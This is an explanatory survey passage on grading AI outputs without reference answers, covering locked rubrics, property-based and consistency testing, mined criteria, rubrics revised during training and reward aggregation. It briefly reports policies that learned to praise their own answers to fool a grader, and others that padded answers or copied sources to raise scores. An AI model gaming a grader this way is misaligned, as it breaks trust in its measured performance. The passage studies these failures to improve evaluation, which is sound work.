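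Such a figure also wouldn't show whether a reworded item is still the same criterion. Suppose a user wants slides that "look professional", and the experts reword this as "all titles use the same font and size, and no text boxes overlap". A program could check the new wording perfectly. But a presentation can meet both conditions and still look amateurish, and a professional-looking one fails if its designer deliberately made one title larger. The reworded item is a new criterion that overlaps with the old one. Comparing the experts' grades with the code's can't show how much the two criteria differ, because the experts are also grading by the new wording. To find out, somebody would have to judge the same files against the user's original request.

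Before writing the rubric, the researchers removed subjective requirements from the task instructions when they couldn't evaluate them reliably.

The human workers' scores suggest that the code and the experts may have applied different standards. An expert checked every file the workers produced and sent it back for revision until it was acceptable. Yet the best human files for each task averaged only 27.8 out of 100, and 29% of the tasks got zero. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to long, difficult tasks and to penalties for unintended damage. They also say that the expert check couldn't cover every detail, so it may have missed a lot. But a zero means that a file failed a basic test of usability or earned no net credit, which is hard to reconcile with an expert having accepted it. The published results don't show whether the experts overlooked serious faults in more than a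 quarter of the tasks or the programs reject work that people would accept.

### Locking the interpretation

A grading system can have some of the benefits of code even when a model still gives the verdicts. A model that rereads a rubric for each text may interpret it slightly differently each time, so Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, fix one interpretation beforehand. A model turns a rubric for student essays into four traits, 20 checklist items, descriptions of the score levels, and rules about the evidence each item needs. Their system, RULERS, uses this same bundle for every essay. It stores the bundle with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text, so that anyone can confirm that two essays were scored by the same rules.

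The model marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and quotes the essay in support. A program checks that the quotation appears in the place cited. In one essay urging readers to join a volunteer program, the model had to decide whether the student used relevant evidence from the source. It quoted the sentence "It made me more aware of people of other countries and their needs." The program can rule out an invented quotation, but the model still has to judge whether the sentence supports the student's claim.

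A statistical model, fitted to 200 texts that people have scored, then turns the marks into a final score. Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with four other ways of using a model as a grader, on four datasets and with four models. They measured agreement with human scores on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. RULERS agreed best in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model. For essays graded with GPT-4o-mini, it reached 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the next best method.

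Part of that lead comes from the statistical step, which the other methods lacked. When the researchers added it to direct scoring, agreement on the essays rose from 0.46 to 0.54. This comparison still isn't quite fair, because RULERS also feeds essay length into the statistical model, while direct scoring supplied only its score. If people tend to give longer essays higher marks, some of the remaining gap comes from length rather than the rubric.

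To test locking by itself, Hong and colleagues kept the rest of the system the same but had the model reinterpret the original rubric for each text. Agreement fell on all four datasets, by 0.02 to 0.07. Each drop on its own is small enough to be sampling error, but the consistent direction suggests that locking helps somewhat.

Locking keeps an interpretation stable, whether or not it is a good one. The researchers compiled each of the four rubrics three times. Across the 12 bundles, only one checklist item had no basis in the original rubric, but the bundles differed considerably in the evidence they required. For a rubric on summaries, an average of 11.7 out of 20 items required a quotation from a single sentence, with a standard deviation of 7.2 across the three attempts. The system would have applied whichever version it locked to every later summary.

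## What can be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

A check on a single answer needs a reference to compare it with, such as the departure time in a timetable or a list of penicillins. For some questions nobody has a reference, because the answer depends on future events or because the system is better at the task than any person. A program can still test whether several answers are consistent with each other, because if they aren't, at least one must be wrong.

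In software testing, a property is a condition that must hold for every valid input. It doesn't give the correct output for any particular input.

### Random inputs and a rule

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) popularized this kind of testing with a small tool for the Haskell programming language. The programmer writes a property that every result should satisfy. A generator draws 100 random inputs, and an oracle, the part of the test that decides pass or fail, checks the property on each result. If a result violates the property, the tool prints the input that caused it.

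Suppose a function should reverse a list. Reversing a list twice should give back the original, but a function that does nothing also satisfies this property. A stricter property is that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. The do-nothing function fails this for [1] and [2], because it returns [1, 2] instead of [2, 1]. Only a correct function satisfies the stricter property and also leaves one-item lists unchanged.

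The generator that produces the test inputs matters as much as the property being tested. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list, and had the tool discard any random list that wasn't sorted. Long random lists are rarely sorted, so in one run 81 of the 100 tests used a list with at most one item. Only the other 19 could expose a function that fails on longer lists. Claessen and Hughes fixed this with a generator that builds sorted lists directly.

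In their experience, about a third of the mistakes they found were in the generators, a third in the properties and a third in the programs, so a failed test doesn't prove that the program is wrong.

### Changing the input

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language models with a method called CheckList. An invariance test changes the input in a way that shouldn't matter and checks that the output stays the same. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a given direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

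The researchers used tweets about airlines to try both on commercial services that rate how positive or negative a text is. The table shows how often each service failed in late 2019. Changes of up to 0.1 in the score didn't count as failures.

| Change to the tweet | Expected effect | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one place name with another | Same rating | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
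| Swap two neighbouring letters | Same rating | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Add a phrase such as "You are extraordinary." | Not more negative | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| Add a phrase such as "You are lame." | Not more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

Adding an insult to a complaint can't make it friendlier, so the test didn't need anyone to decide how positive each tweet was. Google's service failed on more than a third of the tweets, rating them as noticeably more positive after the insult was added.

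A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. All three services correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the services weren't unfair enough to fail such a simple test.

The same tests would work on the medical chatbot. If the patient's name changes, the chatbot should still recommend the same antibiotic. If the patient adds that she is allergic to penicillin, it should no longer recommend amoxicillin. Neither test requires a doctor to decide which antibiotic is best.

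### Answers that can't all be right

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) generalizes these tests. If several questions are related in a known way, their correct answers must be related in a corresponding way. If the model's answers aren't, at least one is wrong, though nobody may know which.

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.70 that an event will happen and, when asked separately, a probability of 0.45 that it won't. The second answer implies a probability of 0.55 that the event will happen. Whatever the correct probability is, the two errors add up to at least 0.15, so at least one of the forecasts is off by 0.075 or more.

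*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures contradictions between a model's forecasts by the money a trader could make from them. If a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 45% chance of not happening, a trader using those probabilities as prices could sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and, for 45 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader would collect $1.15, pay out $1 in either case, and keep 15 cents.

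Their actual measure assumes a market in which prices move as people trade, and takes the largest profit that a trader can guarantee. For forecasts *a* for an event and *b* for its negation, this is

violation = −2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

The violation in the example is −2 ln(√0.385 + √0.135), or about 0.024. Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, which miss a total of 1 by 0.10, have a violation of roughly 0.01. The formula is stricter near 0 and 1, so forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 have a violation of 0.057 even though they miss by the same amount.

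Language models often fail these checks. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs from forecasting websites and 52% of those from news articles. Fluri and colleagues used a more lenient limit, accepting two probabilities that summed to between 0.8 and 1.2. GPT-3.5 still failed in 52.6% of cases and GPT-4 in 10.9%. But GPT-4 failed in 58.8% of cases on Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A.

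Consistency checks also find mistakes in systems that play better than any human. On a chessboard with no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the position doesn't change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), on 200,000 such positions. Its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. An algorithm that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random inputs can be misleading.

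The approach also works where people disagree about the right answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to decide on bail for 1,560 defendants. In 78 cases, it denied bail but then granted it when the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse.

### Consistent but wrong

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues define, including the negation check. It fails the check that P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(A and B), because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

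Violations of that rule correlated strongly with lower accuracy. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. Across forecasters, the correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be slightly less accurate on the news questions.

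Even a high correlation doesn't mean that removing contradictions improves forecasts, because stronger models may be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with consistent ones. Their method would turn a 0.70 probability that an event will happen and a 0.45 probability that it won't into about 0.63 and 0.37, which is still badly wrong if the correct probability of the event is 0.20. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

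In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to repair forecasts by GPT-5.1. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its negation and a set of alternatives whose probabilities must add up to 1.

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the sum rules |
|---|---|---|
| Move the numbers to a consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
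| Have a model reconcile them without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Combine ten runs on the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model to reconcile the forecasts and their reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

Two of the repairs removed every contradiction, but one made the forecasts slightly better and the other made them worse. The trained model did best, partly because its training also rewarded accuracy on questions with known outcomes. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the forecaster's reasoning from the trained model, the improvement in accuracy shrank to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore depended on the evidence in that reasoning, which the consistency rules don't contain.

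Training for accuracy can improve consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on questions generated from news articles and rewarded it based only on actual outcomes. Its long-term forecasts also became more consistent.

A consistency check is awkward to use as a reward because a violation doesn't show which answer is wrong. Penalizing both answers may push the model away from a correct one. Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better.

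### Properties of a faithful summary

A summary is faithful if it makes no claim that its source doesn't support. Suppose a newspaper article reads: "Acme sued Birch for $5 million over a late delivery. The court dismissed the claim." Without a reference summary, a tester could still check several properties of the system that summarizes it:

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| The summary invents no names or amounts. | Look up each name and amount in the article. |
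| The choice of names doesn't matter. | Rename Acme "Cedar" throughout the article. Only the name should change in the summary. |
| Amounts carry over. | Change $5 million to $8 million. If the summary gives an amount, it should change too. |
| The outcome carries over. | Replace "dismissed" with "upheld". If the summary gives the outcome, it should change too. |

A program can do most of the lookup in the first row. The other tests run the summarizer twice and compare the facts in the two summaries rather than the wording, which may vary from run to run.

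Suppose the summarizer always confuses the two sides of a lawsuit and writes: "Birch sued Acme for $5 million over a late delivery. The court dismissed the claim." This summary passes all four tests. A fifth test, that swapping the companies in the article should swap them in the summary, doesn't help, because the summarizer reverses them both times. Comparing a system's outputs with one another can't reveal a mistake if the wrong outputs still have the expected relationship. Catching this mistake requires working out who sued whom in the article and the summary, and a simple program can't do that kind of interpretation.

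A summary can have all of these properties and still be unfaithful, and some of the properties aren't strictly necessary for faithfulness. For example, if an article reports 12 injuries in one city and 8 in another, a faithful summary may report 20 in total. A program that looks for "20" in the article would fail that summary.

### How well models write property tests

Tools can infer some properties from recorded runs of a program, but a language model can also read the documentation and write tests of whether the program behaves as documented. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 that did this for 100 Python packages. The agent wrote properties, ran the tests, discarded failures that looked like false alarms and produced 984 bug reports.

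Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 reports, drawn from the 80% that a model had ranked highest. They judged 56% valid, and 32% both valid and worth sending to the developers. Of the 21 reports with top marks under a later scoring scheme, 18 were valid. They estimate a cost of about $10 per valid bug, which is probably too low for the full set because the sample left out the lowest-ranked 20%.

One valid bug was in NumPy, a widely used library for numerical computing. A function that should never return negative random numbers sometimes did, and the developers accepted a fix. Another report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent had tested the seemingly obvious property that this date is always a Sunday, but for the Julian calendar it sometimes wasn't. The developers replied that this was intended, because the calendar systems differ. Such cases are hard even for people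 to judge. Before discussing their verdicts, the two reviewers' agreement was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These reviews can't show how many bugs the agent missed. To measure that, *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. An agent got credit for a bug if one of its tests failed on the faulty code and passed once that bug was removed.

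When told to write property tests, the models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%, but only 39.3% when told simply to write a failing test, largely because it tended to stop after finding one bug.

Jing and colleagues also examined samples of unsuccessful tests. Among property tests, 31% discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and another 31% drew inputs from too narrow a range. Among ordinary tests, which compare the output with an expected value, 59% had the wrong expected value. Property tests often avoid that mistake, but they can't find a bug if none of the inputs they run trigger it.

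Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, ran the agent that Maaz and colleagues had built on ten larger programs, including databases and compilers, this time with Claude Opus 5. They sent 180 bug reports to the developers:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed as a new bug | 65 |
| Confirmed, but someone else had already reported it | 44 |
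| Rejected | 3 |
| Awaiting an answer | 68 |

Of the 180 bugs, 24 were crashes, hangs or similar errors. The rest were wrong results, which a test can detect only if it contains a rule about what the result should be. For example, the database ArangoDB returned no value when replacing text within an empty string, when it should have returned an empty string.

Naziri and colleagues filtered the bug reports, so the low number of rejections is weak evidence of the raw tests' accuracy. A model first removed likely false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced each case before reporting it. In a separate part of the study, they examined 30 randomly chosen test failures, and only 9 were genuine.

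Documentation also stated the property behind 78% of the agent's tests, so the agent could usually look up what the program was supposed to do. It wouldn't have that advantage with a criterion such as "the summary is faithful".

Even a documented property can be hard to test if the output doesn't reveal the relevant behaviour. The job scheduler cronie has rules for whether a line in its configuration file is a setting or a job, but it doesn't report how it reads a given line. The agent worked around this by using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings. Its test wrote 1,000 settings followed by the line in question, so an error meant cronie had read that line as another setting.

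## Can the criteria be learned from examples?

When rules aren't documented, it may still be possible to learn them from other records, such as logs of how programs ran, corrections people made, and their choices between answers. Several methods infer criteria from such records instead of having someone write them by hand.

### Rules from recorded runs

Ammons, Bodík and Larus introduced specification mining in *Mining Specifications* (2002) because programmers were reluctant to write formal specifications. Their tool observes a running program, finds frequent sequences of operations, and summarizes them as a state machine, a diagram of which operation may follow which. If 97 of 100 recorded runs open, read and close a file, and the other three never close it, the tool could learn that a program should close every file it opens. A programmer who checked the three exceptions would probably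 find a bug.

The project's web page, *Specification Mining*, gives the guiding maxim as "Common behavior is correct behavior." This fails when a mistake is common. If 97 of the 100 runs never closed the file, the tool would treat leaving files open as normal and the three correct runs as exceptions. An expert therefore has to examine and refine the mined rules before anyone uses them to check programs.

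*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a tool that infers simple rules from recorded runs of a program, such as that a value is never zero or always lies within a certain range. If a program calculates drug doses and every recorded run is for an adult weighing between 45 and 110 kg, the tool may report that a patient's weight always lies in that range. This is true of the recorded runs, but nobody intended it as a rule, and a young child would violate it.

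*Adversarial Specification Mining* (2021) presents a tool that generates unusual test runs to find inaccuracies in the rules mined so far. For example, a run with a 20 kg patient would remove the false limit on weight. But the new runs come from the same program, so they are unlikely to expose a mistake that the program always makes.

### Rules from corrections

A correction shows what someone wants better than an ordinary run does, because it marks something the person found wrong. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) looks for checks in the successive versions of a prompt (the instructions a developer gives a language model), since each edit suggests one. In the main example, the model writes a note explaining why a user might like a certain film. The developer first adds that the note should be concise, then changes this to at most 100 words, and later forbids any mention of the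 user's race.

Their system, also called SPADE, has GPT-4 list possible criteria for each edit and then write Python functions to check them. For a vague criterion such as "concise", GPT-4 may write one function that counts sentences, another that counts words and a third that asks a model whether the reply is concise. SPADE uses every edit instead of only the final prompt, partly because developers often delete instructions to save money but still expect the same behaviour. Some functions are poor. In early use, GPT-4 turned criteria such as "avoid unrelated ideas" into functions that searched the reply for phrases like "unrelated".

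SPADE generated 416 candidate functions for nine real prompts, and many were redundant or faulty. It rejects an output that fails any chosen function, so wrongful rejections accumulate. In an outfit-suggestion task, 67 functions each rejected no more than 25% of the good outputs, but together they rejected 88%.

SPADE therefore has to choose the functions as a set. It uses about 75 outputs per task that people have labelled good or bad, and solves this problem:

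minimize the number of functions in *F*, subject to coverage(*F*) ≥ α and false failure rate(*F*) ≤ τ

Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one function in *F* rejects, and the false failure rate is the same share for good outputs. Shankar and colleagues set α to 0.6 and τ to 0.25, so a set had to reject at least 60% of the bad outputs and at most 25% of the good ones. The problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, but a standard solver took at most about a second on these tasks.

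The smallest set can leave out useful checks. When the task was to write emails to new customers, a single function caught every bad output in the sample, so SPADE chose only that one. It would not have added a check for a fault that was missing from the sample.

A second version of SPADE therefore minimizes the number of chosen functions plus the number of omitted functions that the chosen ones don't make redundant. For example, checking that the output is a list of at least two items makes it redundant to check that the output is a list. GPT-4 identified such pairs, and 82% of them were correct. The table gives total function counts and rates averaged across the nine tasks.

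| Method | Functions kept, out of 416 | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every function that meets the 25% limit by itself | 235 | 99.7% | 31.6% |
| Smallest set | 18 | 75.1% | 12.2% |
| Smallest set, counting omitted functions that aren't redundant | 168 | 92.7% | 10.3% |

The second version caught most of the bad outputs while rejecting far fewer good ones than the simple method. Both versions of SPADE chose their functions using the same outputs they are scored on in the table, so they would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Edits also show only what a developer noticed and wrote down. If the model was polite from the start, the developer may never have added an instruction to be polite, and SPADE would have no edit from which to infer that criterion.

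### Rules from preferences

People often choose the better of two replies without giving a reason. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the choice alone doesn't identify which criteria a reply met, although the verdicts on those criteria determine which reply gets the higher score. A doctor comparing two replies to the patient with a penicillin allergy may prefer one because it is safer or because it is easier to read.

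In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) look for principles that explain many choices at once. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which a model judges replies by a written list of principles, called a constitution. In their method, a model looks at each pair of replies and proposes principles that would explain why one was chosen, such as "select the more polite output". The method then groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.

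It then tests every remaining principle on all the pairs. For each pair, the model picks the reply the principle favours or marks the principle as irrelevant. A principle that predicts 30 choices correctly and 10 wrongly scores +20. The method drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs and keeps the highest-scoring of the rest.

The test of the finished list is whether a model can use it to predict choices that were not used in the mining. A good score may only mean that the model already shares people's preferences, and GPT-4o predicted ordinary choices about as well without the list. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed the choices, labeling the worse reply as better. Without a list, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices. With principles mined from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed choices in 65 new pairs, so the principles carried information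 from the examples.

A principle can predict choices without being the reason for them. Findeis and colleagues tested some suspicious principles on 5,115 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" was relevant to 97% of the pairs and predicted 57% of those choices correctly. Few people would choose an answer because it was too long, but the longer answers may have contained more useful information. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well, and that their method can't show which principles people used.

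The difference matters when a rule is used as a reward. Suppose the longer reply is also the more complete one in every pair. "Prefer the longer reply" and "prefer the more complete reply" would then predict the same choices, and testing on more such pairs wouldn't separate them. But a policy trained on the length rule could raise its reward by padding its answers. To tell the rules apart, someone would have to collect choices where they disagree, such as between a long, repetitive reply and a short, complete one.

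In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues create a separate rubric for each prompt instead of one list for many choices. A model writes the rubric from the prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. For example, one prompt is to put "I was delighted to hear from you" into the negative. The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." The resulting rubric includes the explicit requirement to use the negative form and a principle drawn from the contrast between the answers, to preserve the original meaning while negating it.

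The model then judges the same two answers with the rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the model picks the rejected answer. This is a weak test because the rubric only has to produce the right choice for the pair it came from. A rubric that rewarded an irrelevant feature of the preferred answer would also pass.

Performance on other prompts is better evidence. Liu, Xu and colleagues used the rubrics to train one small model to write rubrics from the prompt alone, and another to choose between answers using those rubrics. The pair averaged 70.1 across a set of benchmarks, compared with 57.7 for the same base model without this training. Training a chatbot on the pair's choices raised its HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8, while training it on the best alternative judge's choices raised it to 22.7. These results combine the benefits of contrasting answers and training on many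 examples, so they don't show how much the contrast contributed.

For the science and medical questions, the preferences came from two reward models rather than people. The models picked the best and worst answers, so rubrics mined from those pairs describe what the models favour, including any biases they have.

### When grading changes the criteria

All of these methods are designed to find criteria that people already hold, but Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people often work out their criteria while grading. They built EvalGen, which adapts SPADE but lets the user edit the criteria before a model writes the checks. In a test on product descriptions, where the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, its four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both sets rejected 39% of the good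 outputs. On summaries of medical conversations, both caught only 33% of the bad outputs.

The researchers then watched nine practitioners use EvalGen to design checks for a model that picks out well-known people and other entities from tweets. The participants needed criteria in order to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, an effect the researchers call criteria drift. Some participants wanted to add criteria after seeing faults they hadn't expected. Others reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them first failed any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. One participant gave some outputs bad grades only to be consistent with earlier grades.

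The participants also understood the same words differently. One criterion was that the output should contain no entities with hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to list "Nike" without the symbol, while another didn't want it to list Nike at all. EvalGen generated the same code for both, which searched for the "#" character and matched only the first participant's grades.

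Drift can make a check wrong without any change to its code. This can happen when someone reinterprets a criterion, whereas adding a criterion leaves the existing checks correct but incomplete. For example, a program that requires every entity to be a proper noun is faithful to the original criterion but not to the revised one. A measurement of faithfulness therefore applies to only one version of a criterion, and grades from before a revision may no longer be a fair test.

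Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, because participants adapted them to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt produces different outputs. They compare this to courts refining their standards as new cases arrive. However, each participant had at most 40 minutes, and most worked on a task the researchers had chosen, so some of the drift may have come from learning an unfamiliar task. A doctor who has reviewed antibiotic advice for years might revise her criteria less.

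### Revising the rubric during training

A model's outputs keep changing during training, so a rubric written beforehand can miss faults that appear later. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) mentions policies that learned to praise their own answers with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often fooled the grader. The paper's method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria as training goes on.

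At each step, the model o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers per prompt. Each pair has one answer from the current policy and one from a comparison model, which is either the policy before training or the policy from the previous step. From these pairs, o3-mini writes new weighted criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight of them to the human-written rubric. Nobody has labelled either answer as better, so o3-mini's output determines which differences earn credit.

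Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of all the criteria that matter, but the rubric includes only some of them. Then

error in the training update ≤ *s* × total weight of the missing criteria

where *s* depends on the policy and not on the rubric. Each missing criterion that o3-mini finds lowers this limit. But the argument assumes that the new criteria really matter, and an irrelevant one would introduce an error of its own.

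The researchers trained a small Qwen model in several ways and compared its answers with a reference model's on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a language model judges which answer is better. AlpacaEval also reports a win rate that corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
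| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| The same, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the policy before training | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Comparing answers in pairs worked better than looking at them one at a time. But most of the gains on AlpacaEval disappeared after correcting for answer length. OnlineRubrics beat the human-written rubrics by up to 8.6 points before the correction and by at most 3.5 after it. The human-written rubrics added 16.4 points before the correction and nothing after it, so the policy seems to have won more often mainly by writing longer answers.

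In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) revised rubrics while training a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 wrote permanent criteria for most questions, based on the results of a web search. At every training step, it compared the model's reports on the same question and added temporary criteria. Positive criteria rewarded useful information that some reports included, and negative ones penalized bad habits, such as copying a source word for word to make the citations score better.

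To limit the amount of grading, the system keeps only the temporary criteria that separate the reports most, as measured by the standard deviation of their scores. It drops any criterion on which all the reports score the same, whether they all pass or all fail. In GRPO this makes no difference at that step, since only differences between rewards count. But if all the reports copied their sources, the system would drop the rule against copying, and later reports could copy without a penalty until GPT-4.1 wrote the rule again. Specification mining similarly misses mistakes that occur in every recorded run.

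Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, compared with 64.9 for OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial system. Revising the rubrics accounts for only a small part of that gain. In a separate comparison, a model trained with only the permanent criteria scored up to 2 points lower, although the gap grew as training continued.

The source of the permanent criteria also mattered. In shorter runs without revision, Shao and colleagues started from a model that averaged 54.7. The average rose to 54.8 after training with one general rubric for all questions, to 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote without searching, and to 56.7 with criteria based on search results.

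## How are many verdicts combined into one reward?

A rubric with 20 criteria produces 20 verdicts on each answer, but GRPO needs a single number. An aggregation rule turns the verdicts into that number.

### The weighted sum

The usual rule, which HealthBench uses for its scores, is to add up the weights of the criteria met, with negative weights for mistakes, and divide by the sum of the positive weights. The table applies this rule to Gunjal and colleagues' published rubric for the patient with severe acidosis. Answer A calculates the whole deficit and recommends replacing all 780 mEq at once. Answer B is brief, recommending 150 mEq and explaining why.

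| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the deficit | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 3 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the deficit as severe | 2 | Yes | No |
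| Leaves out the risks of correcting too fast | −1 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | 9/22 = 0.41 | 9/22 = 0.41 |

The rewards are equal, although answer A recommends more than five times the right dose.

Dividing by 22 makes rewards comparable between questions with different rubrics. It doesn't affect the advantages in GRPO, because all the answers in a group share a rubric and the advantage formula cancels any common scale. For the same reason, deducting a point for a mistake has the same effect as adding a point for avoiding it. Many systems also set negative totals to zero, which does affect the advantages, because an answer with a total of −8 then gets the same reward as one with −1.

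The sign of a criterion's weight has to match its wording. Gunjal and colleagues trained with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for "pitfalls". They say they worded the pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation". With these weights, answer A gets 0.38 and answer B gets 0.49. But the pitfall in the published rubric has negative wording, as shown in the table. A weight of +0.9 on that wording would reward answers for leaving out the risks.

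### Choosing the weights

Model-assigned weights may not help much. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on several versions of the same rubrics and tested them on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The model trained on the full rubrics scored 37.2%, compared with 38.8% when the importance labels were removed. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

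In an earlier method, Rule-Based Rewards, OpenAI fitted the weights to examples. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes using the method to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse. A model estimates the probability that simple statements about a reply are true, such as that it contains a short apology or criticizes the user. The reward is a weighted sum of about 20 values calculated from these probabilities, plus the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness.

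To fit the weights, a model wrote four replies of known quality to each prompt. For a harmful request, these might be an ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as scolding the user, and a reply that complies. The fitting procedure then minimized the average of this quantity over pairs of replies:

loss = max(0, 1 + reward of the worse reply − reward of the better reply)

The loss is zero only if the better reply leads by at least 1. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

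In a human evaluation, 97.3% of replies from the model trained with the rules were free of unsafe content, and the model avoided needless refusals 97.0% of the time. A model trained on people's safety ratings scored 100% and 84.7% on the same two measures. The first model scored 97.1 on F1, which combines safety and usefulness, and the second scored 91.7, but a model trained only to be helpful already scored 95.8. The method also needed a strong grader, since training with smaller graders led to more needless refusals. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest judged 43.8% correctly.

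Even equally weighted criteria may not have equal influence. Some graders return a degree of confidence instead of yes or no, and they may score good and bad answers further apart on some criteria than on others. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a criterion's "reward gain" as the average gap between the scores of answers that meet it and answers that fail it. If the gap is 4 points for "names a dose" and 1 point for "is easy to follow", the dose criterion counts four times as much.

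Fan and colleagues found that equalizing these gaps made the rankings worse. With the original scores from one small grader, the rewards ranked every answer correctly in 75.3% of groups. When they equalized the gaps using the true verdicts, the share fell to 70.3%, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the noise in it. Converting the scores to yes or no reduced the share to 31.4%, since binary verdicts produce many ties. The best method they tested keeps the continuous scores but limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers.

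### One score for the whole rubric

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum "explicit aggregation". In "implicit aggregation", the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. Nobody has to choose a formula, but a developer can't trace a low score to the criterion that failed.

The researchers compared the two on their medical questions and on 20,625 science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both from reference answers. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers also tested three other rewards for comparison: a rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric, a similar rating against the reference answer, and a weighted sum over four generic criteria, such as conciseness, used for every question.

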